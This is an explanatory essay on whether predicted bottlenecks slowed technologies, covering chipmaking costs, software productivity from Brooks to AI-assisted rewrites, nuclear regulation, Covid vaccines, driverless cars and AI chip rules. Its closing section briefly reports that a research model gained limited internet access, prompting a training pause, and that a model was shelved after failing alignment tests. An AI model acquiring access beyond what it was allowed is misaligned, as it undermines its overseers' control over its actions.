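Even when chip density doubled on time, each doubling tended to take more work than the last. *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, quotes a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that doubling a chip's density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their data run to 2014, so the number of researchers needed grew by about 7 per cent a year.

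Sceptics who said that the next step in chipmaking would be harder were nearly always right, but the industry kept pace by hiring more researchers. It could afford them because chip sales grew quickly. The number of researchers cannot grow by 7 per cent a year forever unless something else, such as AI, starts to do their work.

Transistor density is still rising, but more slowly than it used to. *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026) cites a roadmap from the Belgian research centre imec in which the distance from one wire to the next falls from about 40 nanometres in the "7-nanometre" generation to about 21 in the "2-nanometre" one. Those generations entered production in 2018 and 2025. If everything on the chip had shrunk in proportion, 3.6 times as many transistors would fit in the same area, a doubling about every four years.

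The newest EUV machines, with the 0.55 aperture, could continue the trend. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced in July 2026 that Intel was using them to make laptop processors in volume. Each machine costs about $380 million. Cutress quotes an estimate that one exposure costs two and a half times as much as on the older EUV machines, so the new ones save money only where a single exposure replaces three or more. Intel can still print the same layers on the older machines, and is using the new ones partly to gain experience. Lapedus reports in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* that TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, has no plans to use them in production soon because they are too expensive.

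It is less clear whether each transistor is still getting cheaper. The trade press has put the price of a finished wafer at roughly $10,000 for the 7-nanometre generation and $30,000 for the 2-nanometre one. With 3.6 times as many transistors on each wafer, the price per transistor would have fallen by less than a fifth in seven years, whereas it used to halve every two years or so. The manufacturer has not published these prices, and they include its profit. Moore's argument that cost would slow progress is therefore "open". Progress has slowed, about twenty years after he began to worry that it would, but technical trouble of the kind that delayed Intel also explains some of the slowdown.

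## Software: the crisis of 1968 and the cost of writing programs

Faster chips are only useful if someone writes programs for them, and until recently people wrote nearly all programs by hand. In October 1968 NATO's science committee sponsored a conference at Garmisch, in southern Germany, where more than fifty specialists from eleven countries discussed why this work so often went wrong. These problems became known as the "software crisis". The organisers gave the conference the deliberately provocative title "software engineering", which implied that programmers ought to have the theory and discipline that other engineers had.

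### What worried people at Garmisch

The largest example was OS/360, the operating system for IBM's new family of computers. A speaker quoted in the conference report, *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), said the system had cost more than $50 million a year while IBM was preparing it and had taken at least 5,000 person-years of work. The speaker attributed these figures to IBM's chairman. IBM delivered the system about a year late, and it needed more memory than planned.

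Another speaker, Harr, gave figures for the software in an electronic telephone exchange. The programmers who wrote the part that handled calls each produced 515 machine words per year, or about two every working day, counting the time spent on design and testing. Those who wrote the compiler, a tool that translates programs into machine code, each produced 2,230. One likely reason is that 83 people had to coordinate their work on the call-handling part, while only nine worked on the compiler.

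Demand for programmers was growing as fast as the programs. One participant estimated that a European computer manufacturer often had fewer than 50 programmers in 1958 and probably had 1,000 to 2,000 in 1968, and asked how many it would need in 1978. Growth at the same rate would have required at least 20,000.

The participants were worried about large systems of a new kind, such as automated air-traffic control for Europe or a single system for all of a hospital's work. Stanley Gill advised against projects that demanded far more than software could yet do, unless the customer could tolerate the risk. But the participants did not expect computing in general to stop. One said that 99 per cent of computers worked tolerably well, and another that there was no crisis in areas such as payroll. Where a task resembled earlier ones, estimates were often accurate to within 10 to 30 per cent.

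Some historians think the participants overstated the problem. Hellige (2006) argues that the organisers greatly exaggerated the crisis and offered ready-made remedies for it, which helped them establish a new profession. Haigh (2010), in *Dijkstra's Crisis*, also examines the familiar story that experts at Garmisch discovered they all had the same troubles, instead of taking it for granted.

Even so, the warning about large systems was sound. The US aviation authority hired IBM in 1988 to rebuild its air-traffic software, and abandoned most of the project in 1994 after the estimated cost had roughly tripled. The replacement for its long-distance control centres was not fully in service until 2015. Software did delay the kind of project that people at Garmisch had warned about, but they gave no dates, so the warning can't be strictly judged.

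### Brooks and the tenfold gain

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the OS/360 project, later made a bottleneck argument with a time limit. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

Brooks divided the work into essential and accidental tasks. The essential tasks are deciding exactly what a program must do, designing its parts to fit together, and testing that design. The accidental tasks are writing the design in a programming language and making it run within the machine's limits of speed and memory. In a payroll program, for example, working out how the tax rules apply to someone who changes jobs mid-year is essential, while fitting the data into a small memory is accidental. He thought the essential tasks were the hard part, and that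 errors in writing the program down were "fuzz" compared with errors in the concept.

The rest of the argument is arithmetic. Suppose that accidental tasks take up a share *f* of the total time, and that a new tool makes them *s* times faster. Then:

overall gain = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

If accidental tasks take a fraction *f* of the time, a tool that made them instantaneous would multiply productivity by only 1/(1 − *f*). If they take half the time, that is a factor of two. For a factor of ten, they would have to take at least nine-tenths of the time, and Brooks did not believe they did. Earlier inventions had already removed much of the accidental difficulty. High-level languages, for example, let programmers write something closer to algebra or English than to machine code, and Brooks reported that most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain.

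Brooks reviewed the candidates of the day, including expert systems, which ran on handwritten rules, and "automatic programming", in which a computer would write the program from a statement of the problem. He expected some of them to help, but none to bring a tenfold improvement.

In the 1995 anniversary edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks concluded that the prediction was holding up after nine years. He estimated that accidental tasks now took up half of programmers' time or less. He called this only an opinion and said that measurement could in principle settle the question.

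Programming productivity has proved difficult to measure. Counting lines of code is a poor test, because a programmer can write the same program in more lines. Some companies instead count function points, a score based on the inputs, outputs and files that a program handles for its users. Commercial databases of finished projects have generally shown gains well below the roughly 26 per cent a year needed for a tenfold gain in ten years. However, these counts usually miss the work that a team avoids by buying a program instead of writing one.

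Brooks's argument held for the decade he named. Its weak point for later decades is the assumption that tools speed up only the accidental tasks. A tool that could also design and test would not be subject to the limit of 1/(1 − *f*).

### Parnas and missile defence

One claim about the limits of software concerned defense against nuclear missiles. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space. Its managers asked a panel of computer scientists what problems the project would have to solve first. One member, David Parnas, who had helped write the software for a Navy attack aircraft, resigned in 1985 and submitted a set of essays with his resignation. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that nobody could ever trust the software for such a system, and stressed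 that this was not a political judgment.

His argument starts from a difference between software and most other engineering. An engineer can test a bridge under a few loads and trust it under the loads in between, because a slightly heavier lorry strains it only slightly more. In a program, changing a single digit of the input can change everything that follows, so a successful test is little evidence about untested cases. Programmers cope by releasing the program and correcting the errors that users find. A missile shield's first realistic use would be in a war, against warheads and decoys that the enemy had designed to confuse the system. That war would be over in less than an hour, so there would be no time to correct anything.

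John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, replied in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but a proof only shows that a program meets its specification, and Parnas had objected partly that nobody could write the specification without knowing what the attack would look like. The members who stayed on the panel proposed building many loosely connected battle stations, so that an error in one would not disable the others. Parnas debated one of them, Charles Seitz, in public, and Bowyer (2002) later built teaching material on safety-critical software around their arguments.

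Software did not decide what happened to the programme. In 1987 the American Physical Society reported that the proposed beam weapons needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. Congress repeatedly gave the programme less money than the government asked for. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the government closed the programme in 1993 after spending about $30 billion. The shield never got far enough to need finished software, so the verdict on Parnas's argument is "open".

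Smaller defence systems provide some indirect evidence. In February 1991 a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, longer than its designers expected, and a small rounding error in its clock had grown until the radar was looking in the wrong part of the sky. Corrected software arrived the next day. Parnas had in mind this kind of error, which appears only in real use. But Israel's Iron Dome has shot down thousands of short-range rockets. Its engineers could learn from each attack, whereas a shield against a full nuclear strike would face only one.

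### How computing spread anyway

Most software can fail without killing anyone, which is a large part of why computing spread despite the difficulties described at Garmisch. Customers accepted programs with errors, and suppliers sent out corrections. Opler had warned at the conference that errors would probably increase exponentially as systems grew. Windows 2000 had more than 63,000 potential defects when it went on sale, according to a leaked Microsoft memo, but businesses still bought it.

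Ready-made software packages made the largest difference to cost. In 1968 a company that wanted a program usually paid someone to write it. Randell notes in *Fifty Years of Software Engineering* that the packaged software industry did not exist when the conference met, and has since been very successful. If a word processor costs $100 million to develop and ten million people buy it, each needs to pay only $10 towards that cost, even if programmers have become no faster. Brooks had advised companies in 1986 to buy software wherever they could.

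The same reasoning applies to parts of programs. At Garmisch, Douglas McIlroy compared programmers to crofters, who farm small plots by hand, and proposed a market in mass-produced software components. That market grew slowly, but open-source software, which anyone may copy and change, eventually served much of the same purpose. In 2001 the programmer David Wheeler estimated that writing one version of the Linux operating system and its accompanying programs from scratch would take about 8,000 person-years. That is more work than IBM had put into OS/360, and anyone could download the result for free.

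Programmers' time was scarce, but computing spread because each hour of their work served more people. If someone had argued from the software crisis that businesses and households would not adopt computers, the verdict on that argument would be "bypassed". Ready-made packages are less help to a customer who needs something no one else needs, and Randell notes that some large one-off projects still suffer from the problems of 1968.

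### Timing programmers with and without AI

AI coding tools can also help with one-off programs, because they write new code on request. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran its first trial of how much time these tools save in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

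METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported the results in a February update (METR, 2026).

| Group | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

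Neither result in the second trial rules out zero effect, but METR thinks a selection effect probably made the measured saving smaller than the true one. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier.

A few missing tasks can distort the result greatly. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take ten hours by hand and nine with AI, and a tenth that takes twenty hours by hand and two with AI. AI saves about 25 per cent of the time over all ten tasks. If the developer withholds the tenth task from the trial, the measured saving is only 10 per cent.

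The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found a 6 per cent speedup overall, but 12 per cent on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. That fits METR's explanation, although a reanalysis cannot measure the speedup on tasks that nobody submitted.

These figures are already old because they describe the tools of 2025. By the spring of 2026, engineers were giving AI agents whole programs to rewrite.

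### Two large rewrites in 2026

Rewriting a working program from scratch used to be a notoriously bad idea. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate typically turns into two years, because colleagues keep adding features to the old version that the new one must match.

Jarred Sumner rewrote Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in the programming language Rust quickly enough to avoid that problem. Bun had many small memory leaks and occasional crashes, often of a kind that Rust prevents automatically. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner 2026), he first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Anthropic's Claude and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Dozens of copies of Claude then translated the rest, with one copy writing each piece of code and at least two others looking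 for errors in it. The first full version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies divided among themselves.

GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent to Rust more gradually. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the engineers replaced it in 128 sets of changes while continuing to release new versions. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) gives the main figures for staffing and cost.

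| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,000 lines of Zig, now about 780,000 lines of Rust | More than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Staff | One engineer, with up to about 64 copies of Claude | One main engineer for roughly three weeks of working time, backed by a team |
| AI bill | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Engineer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |

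If Sumner's estimate is right, the rewrite took about a hundredth of the labour, but the saving in money was smaller. Assuming an engineer costs $300,000 a year, three engineers would have cost $900,000 for a year. The AI and eleven days of Sumner's time together cost about $175,000, roughly a fifth as much. For GitHub, a team of five working for eighteen months would have cost $2.25 million, about sixteen times the combined cost of the AI and three weeks of one engineer's time. The GitHub comparison leaves out the time of colleagues who reviewed the work and connected the new software to other programs (Jovanović 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*).

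Both comparisons depend on the engineers' own estimates of how long the work would have taken by hand, and METR's first trial showed that such estimates can be far off. Sumner works for Anthropic, and GitHub sells Copilot, so both companies had an interest in a good result. But the estimate for Bun would have to be ten times too high to reduce its hundredfold saving in labour to tenfold, and the developers in METR's trial were wrong by much less than that.

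### Whether Brooks's claim still stands

A tenfold saving in labour now looks real for rewrites. This is consistent with Brooks's arithmetic, because a rewrite is almost entirely what he called accidental work, since the old program already specifies what the new one must do. Bun also had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that did not depend on the one Sumner was replacing, so the agents could check at any time whether the new code worked.

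Even then, some of the specification was missing. Sumner reports 19 known errors that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a safety check in the old language also performed a necessary step. Rust leaves that kind of check out of finished versions, so the step disappeared. Osmani's *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (2026) describes a broader version of the problem in old systems, where much of what the software must do exists only in people's memories and other teams' expectations.

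Engineer's Codex argues that agents do less well on new software than on rewrites because nobody can check the result against an existing program, and people often discover what they want only by trying something and changing it. If deciding what to build and checking it take half the time on a project, and AI makes the rest a hundred times faster, the project goes only about twice as fast. AI tools also help with design and testing, as when agents reviewed each other's work on Bun, so the true gain could be larger. No controlled trial has yet measured the gain with the tools of 2026. Brooks's claim therefore fails for rewrites, at least when measured in labour, and is "open" for software as a whole.

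Checking code has already become a bottleneck at some companies. *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (Mitic and Kelly-Fenton, 2026) describes how an agent that updates code across thousands of projects created a backlog of changes awaiting approval. GitHub dealt with the problem partly by having people read less of the code. Jovanović notes that no human read all 800,000 lines of the new Copilot software, so its engineers had to rely on automated tests for much of what reviewers once checked by eye.

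## Regulation and slow adoption: comparing countries, industries and decades

GitHub's engineers could stop reading every line of their agents' code because no law requires a person to read it. Companies that build reactors, make vaccines or run taxis have less freedom, since a regulator must approve what they sell. Even after approval, customers may take years to change how they work. One country's history rarely shows how much delay this causes, because prices, demand and the technology all change in the same years. Comparing places that regulated the same technology differently gives better evidence.

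### Nuclear power in the United States

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, forecast 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of US nuclear capacity by 2000. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, by the government economists Gielecki and Hewlett, compares this forecast with the 99 gigawatts in place in 1994. Capacity was about the same in 2000. In 1974 the lowest official forecast for 2000 was still 850 gigawatts, but it fell to 625 the next year, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

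People identified the obstacles to nuclear power early enough for this case to count as evidence about bottleneck arguments. By the end of September 1974, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine. The government's industry report for that year, quoted by Davis (2019) in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, blamed an unexpected drop in demand for electricity and the difficulty of raising money during high inflation.

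Others blamed safety rules. In February 1975 the Harvard student newspaper reported on a study by Irvin Bupp of Harvard and three MIT researchers (Finegold, in *Soaring Costs May Halt Construction Of Nuclear Plants*). They found that public concern about safety was the main reason for rising costs, because it had forced delays and redesigns, and that the country might build far fewer reactors than planned. One of them, Jean-Claude Derian, told the paper that they were assessing the present and not predicting the future, which makes the study harder to score as a forecast.

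In 1981 the energy analyst Charles Komanoff predicted that reactors finished in the mid to late 1980s would cost between 1.75 and 2.65 times as much to build as coal plants. In *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject* (1985), he reported that the ratio was averaging between 2.0 and 2.5. Because nuclear fuel is cheap, a reactor could cost 20 to 40 per cent more to build than a coal plant and still compete, but not twice as much.

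### Demand, interest rates or regulation?

Gielecki and Hewlett's figures allow a rough estimate of how much slower growth in demand mattered. Electricity use grew by 8.3 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973 and by 2.9 per cent a year from 1974 to 1993. Over the 27 years from 1973 to 2000, demand would grow 8.6-fold at the earlier rate and 2.2-fold at the later one. The country therefore needed only about a quarter of the electricity that the old trend implied. If nuclear power had kept its planned share of this smaller total, the low forecast of 825 gigawatts would have shrunk to about 210. Replacing the 8.3 per cent rate with the 7.1 per cent rate of 1960 to 1972 gives about 280.

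So demand alone was enough to make the forecast wrong, but another cause must explain why the country ended up with 98 gigawatts and not 200 or more. The two causes are also hard to separate completely, because expensive new power stations raised electricity prices, which gave customers a reason to use less.

Coal plants are a useful comparison for nuclear plants because both faced the same slump in demand and the same interest rates. "The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future", a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's report to Congress *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), compares the two. Utilities cancelled more than 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983, over twice the number of coal units they cancelled. The real cost of nuclear plants rose more than fivefold between those completed in 1971 and those due in the 1980s, while the real cost of coal plants rose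 about threefold. Coal plants took about five years to build throughout the period, but reactors licensed between 1971 and 1974 took an average of ten.

The same chapter calculates that, at a real interest rate of 5 per cent a year, interest adds 21 per cent to the real cost of a plant that takes eight years to build and 33 per cent to one that takes twelve. A four-year delay therefore makes the plant about 10 per cent more expensive. Excluding interest, reactors begun in 1976 and 1977 cost 3.4 times as much to build as those begun ten years earlier. High interest rates did more harm by making it difficult to borrow at all than by raising the cost of each plant. By 1981 utility shares sold for only 70 per cent of the value of the assets behind them, so utilities had good reason to drop the projects that tied up the most money.

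Regulation explains part of the rise in nuclear construction costs. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke 2026) cites Komanoff's count of official guides on acceptable design and construction, which grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. The new guidance often applied to half-built reactors, so workers sometimes had to tear out finished work and redo it. New earthquake rules replaced simple pipe supports that cost several hundred dollars with shock-absorbing ones that cost many thousands. Manual labour rose from 3.5 hours per kilowatt of capacity for a plant started in 1967 to 21.6 hours for plants due in the early 1980s.

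But plants under the same regulator varied widely in cost. Duke Power's McGuire station in North Carolina cost about $840 a kilowatt, compared with more than $3,500 for Shoreham on Long Island. The chapter estimates that a utility with five earlier nuclear sites could build its next one for 30 to 40 per cent less than a first-time builder. Labour was also more expensive in the Northeast, but a gap this large suggests that good management could offset much of the cost the rules added.

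### The same reactors in France and South Korea

In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those built in the world. They used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if each plant had been built in one night. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear think tank where two of the three researchers worked, concludes that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to become more expensive. Pielke gives many of the underlying figures. Costs in the table are in 2010 dollars.

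| Country | Overnight cost per kilowatt | Construction time |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 in the 1960s, up to nearly $11,000 for reactors finished after 1979 | From 40–60 months to 150–200 |
| France | Modest rises within a series of similar reactors, larger ones when the design changed | Typically 65–90 months for the main series |
| South Korea | About $3,500 for the first reactor (begun 1972), $1,690 by 1997, then $1,762–2,061 for the newest | From roughly 50–58 months in the 1990s and 2000s to 72–79 |

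The American reactors most affected were those under construction in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Their median cost was 2.8 times that of earlier plants, and they took 2.2 times as long to build.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, dispute the conclusion because leaving out interest hides much of the harm done by delays. They say the French figures omit €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs, and that the full cost including interest was €106 billion, not €73 billion. South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era, and its figures came from the state-owned utility, with no independent audit. Koomey and his colleagues also point out that 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations came before Three Mile Island.

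These objections are stronger against the claim that nuclear costs need not rise than against the claim that the United States did unusually badly. The missing €10 billion would add 14 per cent to French construction costs, whereas American costs rose several times over. Construction times, which are much harder to distort with accounting, show the same gap.

It is less clear that regulation caused the gap. France and South Korea each had one state-owned utility that repeatedly built similar reactors. The United States had dozens of utilities buying from four manufacturers, so almost every plant was a new design. As Koomey and colleagues argue, each country's costs reflect its institutions, and safety rules are only one of those.

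The verdict on weak demand as a limit on the 1972 forecast is "held". Safety regulation is "open", because the evidence doesn't show how many more reactors utilities would have built if the rules had stayed the same. The Office of Technology Assessment predicted in 1984 that, without major changes, the United States was unlikely to expand nuclear power in the twentieth century beyond the reactors already under construction. It was right, but it listed demand, costs, operating problems, regulation and public opposition together, so its correct prediction is weak evidence about which of them mattered most.

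### Covid vaccines

Vaccine regulation looked like a similar obstacle in 2020. In late June, a team led by Jonathan Kimmelman of McGill University asked 28 vaccine experts, with a median of 25 years' experience in the field, when a Covid vaccine would reach the public. American officials were suggesting early 2021. According to the McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion*, the experts thought that summer 2021 was the best case and that it might take until 2022. According to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (2020), they saw a 40 per cent chance that the first large trial would fail to show a benefit, and just over half thought the hurry was making errors more likely.

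On 9 November Pfizer announced that its vaccine was more than 90 per cent effective. Britain began vaccinating on 8 December, and the United States authorized the vaccine three days later. At first only people at high risk could get it, but by 19 April 2021 every American adult was eligible. That was about two months before the experts' best case for the general public, and the officials had been roughly right.

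Respondents to a May 2020 survey seem to have shown better judgment than the specialists, who looked more pessimistic partly because they had to give dates. Most of the respondents, over 1,000 virus researchers, thought a vaccine was likely within 18 months (*Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*). The paper called this very optimistic, since a new vaccine usually takes ten years and even the hurried Ebola vaccine took five. The 18 months ran until November 2021, so someone who expected a vaccine that autumn could have agreed with both the respondents and the specialists.

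*A Journey From SARS-CoV-2 to COVID-19 and Beyond*, a review from the first year of the pandemic, mentions leading researchers who doubted, for technical and regulatory reasons, that a vaccine could be ready in 18 months. Companies normally finish one stage of testing before they pay for the next, and build a factory only when they expect approval. If each stage takes a year or two, with time for planning in between, it is not surprising for development to take ten years.

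In 2020 companies and governments ran these steps at the same time. Moderna gave its first volunteer a dose in March and began its final trial on 27 July, while still following people from the earlier ones. Pfizer combined the stages into one continuous trial. Through Operation Warp Speed, the American government paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, accepting that it might have to throw some doses away. Regulators read the data as they came in instead of waiting for a complete application.

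British and American regulators still required a large trial, and comparing countries suggests how much this delayed vaccination. Britain authorized the Pfizer vaccine nine days before the United States, where the regulator wanted two months of safety data on at least half the volunteers. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August, before its large trial had started and almost four months before Britain authorized Pfizer's. But skipping the trial gained Russia only a few days, largely because its factories struggled to produce enough doses. Moscow opened its mass vaccination centres on 5 December, three days before Britain began vaccinating.

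Slow testing and approval counts as a "bypassed" bottleneck. Luck helped, because the virus was spreading so fast that the trials soon recorded enough infections to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. Scientists had also spent years studying related coronaviruses and developing messenger RNA vaccines. The specialists had good reasons for their forecast, but they seem to have underestimated how far governments would go to save time.

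### Factory electrification and the wait for computers to pay off

Adoption can take decades even without regulatory barriers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, by the economic historian Paul David (1990), offers an explanation, using the electrification of American factories as a precedent. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. They took about another twenty years to reach half.

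In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners who switched to electricity often just replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved some energy. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor. Without the heavy shafts, owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. A fault in one place no longer stopped the whole plant.

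Few owners would tear down a working factory to get these benefits. David found that the industries that electrified early, such as tobacco and transport equipment, tended to be growing fast and so were putting up new buildings anyway. All industries could buy the same motors, so the comparison supports David's view that old buildings were the obstacle. Manufacturing productivity grew faster in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

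David's bottleneck argument about electricity is hindsight, because he identified the limit about seventy years after the event. He made his argument about computers in advance, suggesting that companies would need time to reorganize around them too, though he gave no date and warned against taking the parallel too literally.

American productivity grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from 1973 to 1995, then by nearly 3 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004. This fits David's account, but some of the improvement came from the computer industry itself, which was making much better machines each year. That raises measured productivity even if no customer reorganizes anything. Later gains in shops and wholesalers, which used computers to manage their stock, are better evidence for David.

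European companies could buy the same computers as American ones, but productivity growth in Europe slowed after 1995. In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen compared companies operating in Britain, where they all faced the same laws. American-owned companies got more out of their computers than other foreign-owned companies, apparently because they managed people differently. This suggests that organization limited the gains from computers, and that some companies overcame this limit much sooner than others.

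The boom also ended sooner than the electrical precedent might suggest. After 2004 American productivity growth fell back to about 1.5 per cent a year and stayed near that level until the pandemic. David's argument explains why a gain might arrive late, but not how large it will be or how long it will last.

### Driverless cars

In the mid-2010s several companies gave dates for driverless cars.

| Forecast | What happened |
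|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla still required its customers to supervise their cars in 2025 |
| Ford, August 2016: large numbers of taxis without steering wheels in 2021 | Ford closed its driverless-car venture in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016: most Lyft rides in driverless cars within five years | Human drivers still gave nearly all Lyft rides in 2021 |

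Other experts raised doubts at the time. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said in January 2017 that nobody in the industry was close to a car that could drive itself anywhere. Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, wrote in *Scientific American* in 2016 that such a car would not arrive until about 2075. Chris Urmson, then head of Google's project, said the same year that the wait might be three years in some places and thirty in others, because companies would start where the roads were easy and the weather was good.

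Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation named a more specific limit in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans die in crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Suppose a company wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its cars are at least that safe. If *r* is the death rate per mile and the cars drive *n* miles without a death, it needs

*n* = ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

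A hundred self-driving cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive the 275 million miles, without a fatality, needed to show with 95 percent confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than human drivers'. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before putting them on sale.

Companies often blamed regulation for delays to driverless cars, and comparing two neighbouring states, Arizona and California, shows how much it mattered. Arizona's governor invited driverless cars in 2015 and imposed very few rules. Waymo, formerly Google's driverless car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. California required permits at every stage, and did not let Waymo charge for rides at all hours across San Francisco until August 2023. California's rules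 could have caused at most this delay of almost three years, and some of it must reflect the difficulty of driving in San Francisco. Arizona had little regulation, but the service there still took five years and at first covered only some quiet suburbs, mainly because of the limits of the technology.

Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American cities. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 a week, about a fortieth of the rides that Lyft's human drivers gave in a typical week of 2024. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles with no one at the wheel, less than half the distance Kalra and Paddock had called for. But injuries are far more common than deaths, so a difference in injury rates can show up much sooner. By Waymo's figures, its cars had about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads.

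If Waymo's fleet of about 2,500 cars in late 2025 counts as a large service, the kind of taxi business Ford forecast arrived about four years late. The cause was roughly the one Pratt had named, the difficulty of making a car that copes with unusual situations. Regulation did not hold driverless taxis back in Arizona, contrary to the argument that it would. Shladover's claim remains open, since even Waymo chooses its cities and maps them carefully before it starts service.

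### Legal limits on AI in 2026

A new American export rule for AI chips may soon allow a similar comparison. The United States had already restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres elsewhere. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that advanced chips have needed a licence since 19 November if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

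The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to such chips entirely. This estimate is unusually easy to score because it includes a specific factor and a number. But it depends on a complete loss of access, which may not happen if Washington grants licences or Moonshot finds other suppliers. Moonshot also has an interest in how serious the rule looks. No release has yet tested the estimate, so it is "open".

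Earlier controls suggest some caution. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the chip embargo was a bigger problem for the company than money. A few months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American reasoning model then on sale. The company was short of chips, but it had found ways to train with less computing power. Chinese companies have remained some months behind the leading American ones, and it is hard to tell how much of that gap is due to the controls.

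Local governments can also limit AI by refusing permission for data centres. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks opposition to them, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of that total was only delayed. For comparison, the largest American technology companies spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. Late equipment and slow grid connections also delay data centres, so residents or councils are not necessarily responsible when one opens late.

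When one place refuses a data centre, developers often build it somewhere else. Singapore paused approvals for new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much land and electricity. Developers went across the strait to Johor in Malaysia, which became one of the fastest-growing data-centre markets in Asia. The pause therefore limited computing in the region much less than in Singapore itself. A ban in one American county probably has a similar effect unless many others follow, but a national or international rule would be harder to avoid.

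### When companies hold back their own models

AI companies have also begun to delay their own work for safety reasons. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that it now trains these models without live internet access and that its stricter safety requirements are slowing releases. It had already announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August.

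During the September pause, news came out that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

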